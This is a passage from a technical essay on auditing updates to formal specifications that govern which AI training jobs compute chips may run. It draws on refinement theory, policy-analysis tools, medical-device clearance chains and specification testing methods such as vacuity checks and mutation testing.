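A_old ∧ ¬A_new             a case that the new contract no longer covers
A_old ∧ G_new ∧ ¬G_old     a case that it covers too weakly
```

A cluster that reports everything but lets in outside data satisfies the first query. If the chips can block outside data, the authority should state this as a guarantee and prove it rather than assume it.

Programmers have long known this rule. In 1994, Liskov and Wing asked in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* when one type of object can replace another without breaking programs that rely on the original. They required the replacement to accept every call the original accepted and to deliver results at least as specific. For example, 32-bit integers can't replace 64-bit ones, because some calculations that used to succeed would fail. But a stack, which always returns the newest item, can replace a bag, which may return any item.

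Some papers state the same rule in terms of sets. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a new contract refines an old one if its assumption allows every behaviour the old assumption allows, and its guarantee allows only behaviours the old guarantee allows. Any system that satisfies the new contract then also satisfies the old one. Each contract's guarantee must first be expanded to include every behaviour outside its assumption. Otherwise the comparison could fail because of behaviours on which the old contract placed no requirement.

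Authors have good reasons to strengthen assumptions, and Narter and colleagues do so themselves. They adapted an earlier study of automatic emergency braking, in which a supervisor program stops the car in urgent traffic conditions and slows it during warnings, to guarantee that the car always gets moving again eventually. The earlier study assumed that urgent conditions repeatedly end and that warnings repeatedly end, but the two could still alternate forever and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that the road is repeatedly free of both at once. The guarantee now holds, but it does not apply to a road where warnings and urgent conditions keep alternating without a gap. An auditor who saw such a change in a log would have to find out how often such roads occur, which a solver cannot determine.

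### Rules that depend on the past

So far each query has concerned a single job. But when a new job uses the results of earlier jobs, the chip rule counts the operations in those earlier jobs, so the hardware has to store information between jobs. Suppose the baseline keeps a running total for each model. In the rule below, *n* is the number of operations in the next job.

```
start:    total = 0
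run n:    allowed only if total + n ≤ 10^25
          then total becomes total + n
```

A new version keeps an itemised record, perhaps to make disputes easier to settle:

```
start:    record = empty list
run n:    allowed only if sum(record) + n ≤ 10^25
          then add n to record
```

The auditor has to compare the sequences of jobs that the two versions permit, because the versions store different things and their formulas aren't directly comparable. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that specification A implements specification B if B allows every externally visible behaviour that A allows. Computer scientists also call this trace inclusion, where a trace is the visible record of one run.

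There are infinitely many traces, and some never end. Abadi and Lamport avoid examining them one by one by using a refinement mapping, which converts each state of the new system into a state of the old one. Here the mapping is *total = sum(record)*. At the start, the record is empty and its sum is zero, which matches the baseline. If the new version allows a job of *n* operations, then *sum(record) + n* is at most 10^25, so *total + n* is too, and the baseline also allows the job. Afterwards the new sum again equals the new total. Since the two versions agree at the start and after every step, the new version can never permit a sequence that the baseline forbids. Matching each step of one system with a step of the other in this way is called simulation.

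Now suppose the authority adds a line that clears the record at the start of each month. An operator runs a job of 10^25 operations in March and continues with another 10^25 in April. The new version permits both jobs, although together they use twice the limit, so this sequence is a counterexample to the claim that the new version is at least as strict as the old one. A query about a single job starting from an empty record would miss it, because each job is within the limit.

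Liskov and Wing offer a quick test for faults of this kind. They let a specification constrain how a value may change over time, and require any replacement to respect those constraints. For example, an authority could declare that a model's total never decreases. The monthly reset breaks this constraint, and an auditor can see this without constructing a sequence of jobs.

Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, restate the method as two conditions, one on initial states and one on single steps, which suits a solver. They warn that a check on single steps may fail in a state that the system can never reach. In their example, a program that averages numbers fails the check if its stored list contains the signal for "ready" in place of a number. The list can never contain that signal, but the auditor has to prove this before dismissing the failure.

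A mapping may also fail to exist even when the new specification is as strict as the old one. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the old specification has a hidden three-bit clock and displays only its last bit. A new system that alternates between zero and one looks the same from outside, but its single bit isn't enough to determine the three hidden bits, so there is no mapping. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding variables to the new specification that leave its visible behaviour unchanged. A history variable records the past, and a prophecy variable predicts a choice the system has not yet made. They prove that with such additions a mapping always exists, given three technical conditions. Manolios later removed the need for those conditions by comparing systems through a form of simulation instead of through traces. Finding the additions can be hard. Lamport and Merz admit that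 they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind.

Checking a mapping is much easier than finding one, so an auditor should not have to find it. The authority knows why it believes the new version is as strict as the old one, and can publish the mapping in the log entry.

The entry should also explain how to read the visible values. Abadi and Lamport point out that if one specification sets a register to −3 and another sets it to the bits 1111100, nobody can compare them without knowing how the bits represent a number. Similarly, if a new specification measured computation in chip-hours instead of operations, the comparison would depend on the conversion rate, and a generous rate could make a looser limit look as strict as the old one.

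Existing tools automate parts of this work. *Building a refinement checker for Z* (Derrick, North and Simons, 2011) describes a program that compares specifications in Z, a mathematical notation. It checks that the initial states match, that the new version can perform each operation wherever the old one could, and that each operation has a permitted effect. Amendment A would fail the second check, since chips would start to refuse jobs with 20-day-old licences. An auditor who cares only about safety can leave that check out. A larger concern is that the program replaces unlimited types with small ones. By default, natural numbers run from 0 to 4. A pass therefore covers only tiny instances, and the program would miss a fault that first appears at the hundredth job.

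Narter and colleagues' program errs in the other direction. It tries to derive each old requirement from the new rules over a few consecutive steps, at most three in their experiments. Success proves that refinement holds for runs of any length. Failure means only that the program found no proof, and they don't guarantee that a longer search would find one.

### Designing a language that a solver can handle

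The Cedar tool avoids inconclusive answers of this kind because Cedar's designers restricted the language. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, wanted comparisons between policies to be decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a correct yes or no in finite time. They accepted that this would limit what people could write. Cedar has no general loops, and a policy can't change data. It can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable. A type checker first examines each policy to ensure that every expression has a direct counterpart in the solver's language.

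Cutler and colleagues also had to avoid statements about all objects of some kind. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but no team can belong to itself, even indirectly. Without this rule, a solver may report a false counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B to A. A formula that states the rule for every team would make the problem undecidable. Any one policy refers to only a finite number of teams and other objects, so their program adds the condition for those alone, and they prove that this is enough.

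The chip rule would almost fit into such a language, because it consists of comparisons with constants, joined by "and". The exception is *ops(j)*, which adds up a chain of earlier jobs of any length. The hardware could compute this total and supply it to the rule as an ordinary number. A solver could then handle the rule, but auditors would have to check the counting separately, as a system with state.

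The language's handling of large numbers and errors would also matter. Cedar stores integers in 64 bits, which allows values up to about 9 × 10^18, so a limit of 10^25 operations would have to be written in larger units, such as trillions of operations. A calculation that exceeds the maximum produces an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. This is safe if the policy permits something, but it can be unsafe if the policy forbids something. For example, suppose a policy forbids any job for which the sum of two counts exceeds a limit. A job large enough to cause an error would escape the prohibition, and could run if another policy permitted it. In a language for safety specifications, any error should cause the chip to refuse the job.

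Every addition to the language also takes effort. Adding dates and durations to Cedar took 26 days of work on the language's formal definition, and a developer then needed eight days and 2,537 lines to extend Torlak's verified translation. An authority should log a change to the language as it would a change to a rule, because changing the language may alter what existing rules mean.

Some requirements cannot be expressed in any restricted language. "No training run exceeds 10^25 operations in total, however the operator divides it" refers to every possible way of dividing a run. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) notes that refinement between contracts is decidable if and only if containment between sets of behaviours is decidable. In a rich enough language, containment is undecidable, so no solver can settle every case. The authority can still publish a proof of refinement,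 which auditors can check with a proof checker. If it supplies no proof and the solver gives no answer, auditors and chips should treat the update as a relaxation, since the authority chose how to write the rule and can write it more simply.

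## What a strictness check cannot see

Classing an update as a relaxation does not show that it does harm. Suppose the chip rule turns out to block the short self-test that every chip runs at the factory, because nobody issues licences for self-tests, and the authority adds an exemption for that one program. A solver would correctly report the self-test as newly permitted, and the update would fail the strictness check just as amendment B did. An update can also pass the check and still do harm, even if the solver and its translation have no bugs.

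### Relaxations with good reasons

In a sample check from AWS, the reference policy allows every action except changing the access rules of a storage bucket that holds sensitive files. A new policy that grants this action fails the check, and AWS suggests the customer might then send it for additional review. A failed check on a safety specification should also lead to additional review.

The reviewers need the full set of newly permitted cases, because the solver's one counterexample may be the most harmless of them. For the self-test, the set fits on one line: a program with a certain hash may run without a licence. Amendment B newly permits small jobs under old licences and large jobs under fresh ones, and the authority gave a reason only for the small jobs. If the log entry had to list the whole set, with a reason for each part, the large jobs would have been listed without a reason.

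The authority should write this list before it drafts the new text. Otherwise it could just list whatever the draft permits. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that follows this order when a language model writes Cedar policies. The system calculates the target from documents that people have reviewed, and fixes it before the model starts writing.

Working out all the requests that one policy allows and another doesn't is harder than finding one such request, but software can do it for some policy languages. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that builds an exact pattern for these requests. Such patterns are hard to read (one example has over 4,000 characters), so a language model writes a shorter version. The tool scores how well the two agree by dividing the number of requests that both cover by the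 number that either covers. If the score is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool by asking 41 software engineers and graduate students to compare two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 recognised from the raw text that the second policy added no access, while 39 did with the tool. Everyone worked with the raw text first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the number to about 30 at most.

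The short patterns are not always right. When the tool described what an altered policy newly allowed, 25 of the 340 short patterns had almost nothing in common with the exact ones. For high-stakes reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting a short pattern only if it matches the exact one perfectly. Even then, the tool has compared strings only up to a fixed length. An authority should log the exact set and treat any summary as a reading aid.

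Individual examples help too, if someone explains them. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who reported difficulty finding where a detailed specification departs from the higher-level one. In a second study, 13 engineers looked at raw counterexamples and then at explained ones, which identified the requirement and the component at fault. Most said the explanations helped them understand the problem better and faster. This is weak evidence, because the study had no control group and mainly collected opinions, but adding such an explanation to a log entry takes little work.

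### How exceptions add up

Refinement is transitive. If version 9 refines version 8, and version 8 refines version 7, then version 7 already permitted every job that version 9 permits. So if every version passes the check against the one before it, the latest is guaranteed to be at least as strict as the first, but excusing even one failure removes that guarantee.

Suppose the authority raises the size limit by 10 per cent every quarter to keep up with the industry. Each time, reviewers see a list of jobs that are slightly larger than the old maximum and find nothing alarming. After six years, the limit has grown by a factor of 1.1^24, or almost tenfold, to nearly 10^26 operations, although nobody approved an increase of that size at once.

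Exceptions can also combine. Version 8 might let hospitals use licences of any age, so that paperwork never delays medical research. Version 9 might let hospitals pay for their chips by running jobs for outside companies. A company could then run a job under a hospital licence that nobody has looked at for ten years.

American regulators have seen this happen with medical devices. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 1995, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a system that tests for illicit drugs. That system became the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, cleared in 2005. The software then became the predicate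 for a test that identifies where a tumour originated, cleared in 2008. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe a metal hip implant whose features combined badly. The maker justified three of the features by citing three different predicates. The implant went on sale without clinical testing, and the maker later had to recall it because it shed particles.

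Substantial equivalence is a much looser relation than refinement, since it allows differences in both directions. A series of equivalence findings is more like a chain of excused exceptions than a chain of passes. Researchers have mostly addressed this by tracing a device's whole ancestry and comparing the technical details, which takes a lot of work. Lefkovich and Rothenberg found 50 devices in the ancestry of one surgical robot, going back to 1981. As a quicker warning sign, they look for changes in the FDA's product category. An auditor could similarly start with the log entries that introduce a new kind of job or licence holder.

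For a specification, software can do the tracing. The auditor compares the new version with the oldest trusted baseline as well as with the last version. The comparison with the oldest baseline will usually fail after any deliberate relaxation, so the list of newly permitted jobs is more useful than the verdict. Every job on that list must also have appeared on the list for some earlier step, because some version must have started permitting it and later versions must have kept it. But reviewers judged each step only against the version before it. The combined list would show them a tenfold increase in the limit, or a company using a ten-year-old hospital licence, so they could decide whether to accept the total change.

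### A faulty baseline, or none

The original chip rule has a fault that no comparison has revealed so far. It requires *age(j)* ≤ 30, where *age(j)* is the number of days since the date on the licence. If a licensing office dates a licence ten years in the future, the licence's age is about −3,650 days, so it meets the requirement and will work for ten years and a month. Amendment A, which refines the original rule, still accepts the misdated licence.

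A pass means only that the new version permits nothing that the baseline forbade. Medical device clearance has a similar limit. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain, substantial equivalence can show that a device adds no new hazards, but if the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. They cite an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices name a predicate that its maker has recalled. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 137 of the 141 main predicates for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 had themselves come through 510(k).

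To find a fault in the baseline, an auditor needs a requirement that doesn't come from the baseline, such as "No job runs under a licence dated in the future." *AutoCedar* notes that many requirements can be written as policies, so the comparison tool can check them directly. The auditor replaces the old specification with the requirement, and a solver returns the misdated licence as a counterexample, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

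Once the authority has corrected the rule to 0 ≤ *age(j)* ≤ 30, auditors must protect the corrected version too. A later version that dropped the correction would still refine the oldest baseline. It would fail only the comparison with the version just before it, so neither comparison can replace the other.

The first specification has nothing to be compared with. If an auditor used a rule that permits nothing as the baseline, every permitted job would be a counterexample, and if the rule permitted everything, any specification would pass. AWS customers can write a reference policy by hand, but AWS's *Checks for validating policies* tells them to review and test it thoroughly first. The FDA has a separate route, De Novo, for devices without a predicate. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the maker of such a device has to demonstrate its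 safety and effectiveness independently. A first specification needs similar treatment, and so does any later version that differs so much from the baseline that reviewers can't make sense of the list of differences.

### When the words stay the same and the meaning changes

A change like the one to `counting.def` can mislead a solver as well as a human reader. Suppose the chip rule limits each customer to 10^25 operations in total. The rule's text contains only the condition *ops(j)* ≤ 10^25, and a separate program calculates *ops(j)* by adding up the customer's jobs. The authority then changes only that program, so that it counts each job separately. A customer submits twenty jobs of 9 × 10^24 operations each. Every job is within the limit, but together they use 1.8 × 10^26 operations, eighteen times the previous total limit.

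*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that customers may split training runs to avoid regulation, and compares this to "structuring" in finance, where money launderers split up their transactions. After the change in counting, a customer wouldn't need to hide the splitting.

A solver that receives *ops(j)* as an ordinary number would pass this update, because the two rules are identical. AWS documents a similar limit in its tool, which uses only the information in the two policies. For example, the tool can't check whether an account belongs to an organisation, so it can't compare policies that depend on membership. Torlak's proofs likewise apply only to requests and data that fit a given schema, the file that defines what kinds of users and objects exist.

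The remedy is to judge both versions by the old definition, but there is a trap. If the auditor inserts the old definition into both texts, they will be identical again and the update will still pass. The new version has to keep its own count when it decides whether to permit a job, and the auditor then measures the permitted jobs with the old count. In the query below, *ops_new* is the count per job and *ops_old* the count per customer:

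```
ops_new(j) ≤ 10^25  and  ops_old(j) > 10^25
```

The customer's second job satisfies this. It counts as 9 × 10^24 operations under the new definition and 1.8 × 10^25 under the old one. The auditor also has to give the solver the rules for each count, or the solver may return impossible cases, such as a job larger than its customer's total.

Changes to the world model can also make a solver's result misleading. The authority might count operations per account instead of per customer and add an assumption that every customer has exactly one account. If the auditor gives the solver this assumption as background, the two counts are always equal and the query has no solution. But a customer could in fact open twenty accounts. The auditor should repeat the query with the old world model, which allows a customer to have several accounts. If the update passes under the new model and fails under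 the old one, its safety depends on the new assumption, which somebody has to verify.

Neither query helps if the old world model was also wrong. A rule can also loosen in effect without any log entry. As training methods improve, 10^25 operations will produce a more capable model than they did when the authority chose the limit. Auditors would catch this only if they reviewed the rules in force at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had proposed a change.

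### A specification that permits nothing

Suppose a drafting error produces this rule:

```
permit(j) = licensed(j) and ops(j) ≤ 10^25 and ops(j) ≥ 10^26
```

No number is both below 10^25 and above 10^26, so the rule permits nothing. It therefore can't permit anything the baseline forbids, and it passes a comparison with any baseline. Such errors are easy to make. Vatsa and colleagues worked with 587 AWS policies, most of them altered copies of 41 policies posted on user forums. Of the 587, 41 allowed no requests.

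A contradiction in the world model is much more dangerous than one in a chip rule, which is at least safe because every chip would stop working and its owner would complain. For example, someone might update one file to assume that a cluster has at least 5,000 chips while another file still assumes that it has at most 1,000. In logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including that a given program never exceeds the limit, so chips would accept a proof of safety for any program. A strictness check that used this world model as background would pass every update, because the solver couldn't find any case in which the assumptions hold.

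Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, describe a specification in B, a method for developing software from formal specifications. It requires a variable to equal both 0 and 1, and most B tools report it as "100% proven". In B, developers are expected to discover this kind of contradiction when they try to write a program that meets the specification, because no such program exists. The contradiction in another of their examples is harder to spot. A developer defines the integers as natural numbers marked "plus" or "minus", then adds the reasonable statement that plus zero equals minus zero. In the proof checker Coq, the definition already implies that the two are different, so adding this statement makes every statement provable.

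No program can detect all contradictions, but a single example that satisfies a specification is enough to show that it has none. Jaeger and Hardin point out that even a dummy program can serve as the example. The authority could publish one job that the rule permits and one situation that satisfies every assumption in the world model, and an auditor would only have to check them. A specification without contradictions may still rule out nothing that matters, and other tests are needed to detect this.

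### Properties that no single run can show

Suppose each chip must select one of the day's jobs for inspection, and the old specification allows it to select any of them. A new version requires it to select the first. Anything a chip does under the new version was allowed under the old one, so the update passes the strictness check. The inspections worked because any job might have been selected, but operators can now put a forbidden job second, and nobody will ever inspect it. An auditor can't see this in the record of a single day, because it depends on all the selections the chip could have made.

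Computer scientists first noticed the problem in systems that handle secrets. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret bit. It is a refinement of the first because it does nothing the first couldn't do, yet it reveals the secret every time. This is known as the refinement paradox.

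Let *T* be the set of all traces that a system can produce. An ordinary requirement, such as "the total never exceeds 10^25", corresponds to a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A refinement produces a set *T′* ⊆ *T*, so *T′* ⊆ *P* as well. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. It corresponds to a collection **H** of acceptable sets, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. Even then, *T′* may not be in **H**. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is guaranteed to preserve exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of traces is acceptable, so is every subset of it.

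Requirements on averages over many runs are hyperproperties too. A system can satisfy "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" while a refinement that keeps only the slow runs violates it.

A malicious developer can exploit the choices that a specification leaves open. In an example from Jaeger and Hardin, a login system has to list its user accounts, in any order. The developer's version lists them in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess, and in descending order otherwise. The developer changes the guess, asks again, and soon has the password, even though every list meets the specification. If AI chips had to send inspectors a list of jobs in any order, a new version could leak an owner's trade secrets in the same way.

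One remedy is to replace the secrecy requirement with a stricter one that survives refinement. Observational determinism requires that if two runs start out looking the same to an outsider, they continue to look the same:

```
for all traces t and t′ in T:
    if t and t′ look the same at the start, they look the same throughout
```

This property is a claim about every pair of traces, so removing traces can't break it. A solver can check it by running two copies of the system side by side and searching for a moment when an outsider could tell them apart. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if *k* traces are always enough to expose a violation of a safety hyperproperty, then checking it amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system.

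This requires the specification to fix every visible choice, including the order of the list in the login example. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical as a general solution. It also doesn't remove every leak, because their developer could return the same list every time but pause for 10 or 20 seconds depending on the password.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, strengthen the comparison between a system and its specification. In their main example, one program may send messages to a second, but no information may flow back. One version of the system silently discards a message if the receiver's queue is full, while another reports to the sender that the queue is full. Both refine the same specification under the usual comparison, which only considers the messages in the queue. With the second version, however,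 the receiver can signal to the sender by filling and emptying its queue. Under the stricter comparison, a step may change what an outsider can observe only if the matching step in the original specification does too, and the security policy must treat both steps alike.

Sun and colleagues used this method to find two hidden channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs separate. Earlier researchers had reported both in the single-core version. The stricter proofs took little more effort than ordinary ones, but they don't cover timing leaks.

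Neither remedy suits the random inspections, which depend on unpredictability. For these inspections, the authority would have to state the requirement explicitly, for example that every job has an equal chance of selection, and auditors would have to check it again for each version instead of relying on refinement.

### When the solver gives no answer

Suppose an application form for licences has room for three whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, which may be negative. A new version of the chip rule permits everything the old one did, and also any job whose form satisfies

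```
x³ + y³ + z³ = 42
```

If no such numbers exist, the addition has no effect and the new version refines the old one. If they exist, anyone who knows them can run any job. They do exist, but mathematicians didn't find a solution until 2019, and each of its numbers has 17 digits. A solver would almost certainly have run out of time. More computing power doesn't solve the general problem, because no algorithm can decide for every equation of this kind whether it has whole-number solutions, as mathematicians have known since 1970. Cedar avoids the problem because its integers have 64 bits, so each variable has a finite number of possible values.

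Solvers also fail on ordinary rules. Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 pairs of AWS policies, and the solver timed out on 26 (4.8 per cent). They excluded these pairs from their results, which is reasonable in a study of a tool. An auditor can't exclude such cases, because an authority that wanted to hide something could write a rule that solvers can't handle. In the rare cases that AWS's tool can't decide, it returns a failure, and the customer can inspect the policy by hand.

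An auditor can often narrow the problem down. The original chip rule has three conditions, so a newly permitted job must break at least one of them, and the auditor can ask about each separately:

```
New(j) and not licensed(j)
New(j) and ops(j) > 10^25
New(j) and age(j) > 30
```

If the solver rules out the first and third queries and times out on the second, any loosening must involve the size limit. The auditor can then search a restricted range, such as all sequences of up to ten jobs. A counterexample in that range would prove a loosening, but if there is none, a longer sequence could still be a counterexample. The audit report should give the result as "undetermined", along with the query, the solver's version and the time limit, so that others can retry the query with a better solver.

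If the authority insists that the update is a tightening, the chips can enforce both rules at once:

```
permit(j) = New(j) and Old(j)
```

This combination can't permit anything that the old rule forbade, whatever the new rule contains. It also doesn't depend on a solver, since a chip only has to evaluate each rule for the current job. If the authority is right, the combination permits exactly the same jobs as the new rule alone, so the authority loses only a little computing time by accepting it.

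## Testing whether a specification says what its authors meant

Enforcing the old and new rules together preserves every mistake in the old rules. To find those mistakes, an auditor needs tests that don't depend on a trusted earlier specification.

Suppose the only requirement in a sorting program's specification is that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A correct sorting program meets this requirement, but so does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) say that many newcomers to verification make this mistake. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring the output to equal the input and still be in order would be too strict, because no program could do both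 for a list that wasn't already in order.

The program that keeps a chip's running total of operations could have a similar gap. Let *before* and *after* be the total before and after a job of *n* operations, where *n* is at least 1, and suppose the whole specification is that the total never decreases:

```
after ≥ before
```

Requiring that the counter never decrease rules out a monthly reset. But a counter stuck at zero also meets this requirement, and it would let an operator keep training the same model forever in jobs of 10^25 operations.

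### Requirements that nothing can fail

The worst case is a vacuous specification, which everything satisfies. Contradictory assumptions are one cause. Certora, which makes a prover for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), gives the example of a rule that applies only when both x > y and y > x. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that by default the prover marks such rules as verified, although they are meaningless.

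Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a simple way to test whether a rule checks anything. The verification tool adds the claim "false" to the end of the rule and tries the proof again. That claim fails in any run that reaches it, so if the proof still succeeds, no run gets that far and the rule has never tested anything. In real specifications, the contradiction that stops every run often comes from several requirements together, which makes it hard to spot by reading.

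A rule can also be empty because its conclusion is always true. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example "x is less than 2, or x is at least 2", which the tool flags as a likely error. The tool also flags conditions that hold in every conceivable state of a system, including states the system can never reach, because they provide no information about the system.

The specification for Notional Finance, a lending service built on smart contracts, contained a vacuous requirement that manual inspection had missed. The code had passed formal verification, but in January 2022 an outside researcher reported that the contracts counted some users' collateral twice. The contracts would have met the vacuous requirement with or without this bug. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, the researcher showed on a private copy of the blockchain how to drain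 all 26.2 million DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar, from one market.

A vacuity check is easy to pass, and Certora advises against using it to measure how much a specification covers. The counter's requirement passes because a counter that went down would violate it.

### Which inputs and outputs a specification mentions

Goldweber and colleagues built their tools for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The least demanding tool is about 300 lines long and doesn't try to prove anything. It checks which inputs and outputs the requirements mention. It raises a high alarm if they mention none of the inputs, as in the sorting example, or none of the outputs; a medium alarm if they constrain only part of the output; and a low alarm if they depend on only part of the input. The counter's specification would get a low alarm because it never mentions *n*.

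On six open-source verified systems, this tool led the researchers to five bugs in three of the specifications. One bug came from a high alarm. The other four came from medium alarms, and the researchers needed less than an hour to identify each.

Two of the five were in the AWS Encryption SDK for Dafny, a verified library that serves as a reference for versions in other languages. Its requirements for encryption and decryption constrained only part of a complicated output. A program that returned a single zero byte, whatever the message, would have passed verification. The actual code appeared correct, but the proof would not have prevented a later change from breaking it.

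### Proving what happens in one case

An auditor can test the chip rule on a single job by putting the job's numbers into the formula. A specification that makes claims about every element of a list or every run of a program is harder to test, because a computer may not be able to evaluate it directly. Goldweber and colleagues therefore use spec-testing proofs, small proofs about how a specification treats a particular case.

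For the faulty sorting specification, they take the input 42, 1, 500 and the output 42, 500, which is missing the 1. They ask the verifier to prove that the specification rejects this output, and it fails. The failure could mean that the specification is wrong or only that the verifier needs more guidance to find the proof. So they ask it to prove instead that the specification accepts the output. This proof succeeds, which shows that the specification is wrong.

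A test of the counter could start with a total of 10^24, add a job of 10^24 operations and end with a total of 10^24. The specification accepts this case but should reject it.

Tests should include cases the specification ought to accept, or they will miss requirements that are too strict. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 proofs to test five small specifications and variants with planted bugs. Together they exposed every planted bug, and only 21 of the 70 tests needed extra lines of proof. Some bugs showed up only in tests of right outputs, and others only in tests of wrong outputs.

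The method did best on QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its specification includes a model of what a malicious computer can do, much as a world model for AI chips would have to describe a dishonest operator. A malicious computer should be able to copy signatures out of any message it receives, but the model allowed this only for some types of message. When the researchers corrected this restriction, the proof of safety failed, and they constructed an attack that violated the protocol's safety property in the model. Two other mistakes made the specification too weak, for example by letting malicious computers use honest computers' signatures they had never received. The original proof succeeded because the mistakes cancelled each other out.

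These proofs used to take too long to write for routine use, but AI agents can now do much of that work. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) used agents to test verified versions of 52 textbook algorithms and found notable gaps in eight specifications. One of the eight, for a table with limited space, described what happened when an insertion succeeded or failed but not when it was allowed to fail, so a table that refused every insertion would have satisfied it. Swamy and Lahiri warn that the tests are small and may have missed gaps in the other 44.

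### Changing the specification to see if anyone notices

Spec-testing proofs only cover cases somebody thinks of. Mutation testing generates suspicious cases automatically, but it needs a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. The tool makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing "≥" with ">", and checks whether the same program still passes. If the program passes a stricter version, the original specification permits something the program never does, which may be harmless or may be a gap.

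The IronSpec tool puts each altered specification, or mutant, through three filters. It discards a mutant that is equivalent to the original or weaker, using the same kind of implication as a strictness check. It then discards mutants that make the specification vacuous. Finally it runs the full proof again with those that remain. Suppose a correct counter adds *n* to the total after each job. Changing the comparison in *after ≥ before* gives five mutants:

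| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| after > before | survives, because the program always adds at least 1 |
| after ≠ before | survives, but is weaker than the mutant above |
| after = before | the proof fails |
| after < before | the proof fails |
| after ≤ before | the proof fails |

The tool shows the tester only the strictest surviving mutants, in this case *after > before*. This mutant differs from the original specification only in forbidding a total that stays the same after a job, so the tester sees the stuck counter without having to imagine it first. The authority can then replace the requirement with *after = before + n*, and no mutant of its comparison sign will survive.

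Goldweber and colleagues tried mutation testing on 14 specifications. Six were their own, two came from an earlier study of planted bugs, and six belonged to the open-source systems. The tool reported 61 surviving mutants, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Most of the false alarms concerned QBFT's malicious computers. A mutant that further restricted these computers always survived, because a protocol that is safe from a strong attacker is also safe from a weaker one.

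Across all the methods, the researchers found ten bugs in the six real systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them all. The table shows which method gave the first hint of each bug.

| Method | What it needs | Bugs | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reading of inputs and outputs | specification | 5 | a logic solver, an Ethereum specification, the AWS Encryption SDK |
| Spec-testing proofs | specification and a person's expectations | 3 | QBFT |
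| Mutation testing | specification, program and proof | 2 | an Ethereum validator protocol, a file server |

The method that took the least effort thus found half the bugs. Mutation testing was by far the slowest, since it has to repeat the whole proof many times. The three runs on QBFT took between 80 and 162 minutes each on a cluster of 21 servers. An auditor with a week to examine an approval would still have time for that, and should do the quick checks on the first day.

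### Changing the program instead

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) puts faults into the program and leaves the specification unchanged. If the faulty program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to exclude the fault. For the counter, the tool might delete the line that adds *n*. The total would then stay the same after every job, so *after ≥ before* would still hold and the verifier would accept the broken program.

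Researchers made 112,810 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. On average, the specifications caught 79 per cent of the mutants in a program. A mutant can survive without revealing a gap in the specification, because many changes to a program don't affect what it does. One person spent eight hours examining 284 surviving mutants from 24 files and found that 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in the specification, and 50 were inconclusive.

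The 77 came from only five weak specifications. One, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value. Other researchers had already found three of the five.

IronSpec produced a smaller share of false alarms, though on different programs. One reason is that a solver can often determine whether one formula is weaker than another, and so discard useless mutants early, whereas no algorithm can always determine whether two programs behave alike. However, mutating programs lets the auditor show the authority a faulty program that satisfies the authority's specification.

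### Random testing of specifications

Proving even simple cases is slow and expensive in Lean, because solvers can handle fewer of its statements automatically. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found that random tests often do the job. Their method, property-based testing, generates many values and looks for one that breaks a stated property. For each example of an input and its intended output, they check that

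- the specification allows the input;
- it accepts the intended output;
- it rejects every other output.

No test can try every other output, so the tool tries random ones and small variations on the right answer, such as a slightly different number or a list with an extra item. For the counter, whose intended total is 2 × 10^24, it might try 2 × 10^24 + 1. The specification accepts this wrong total too, which exposes the gap.

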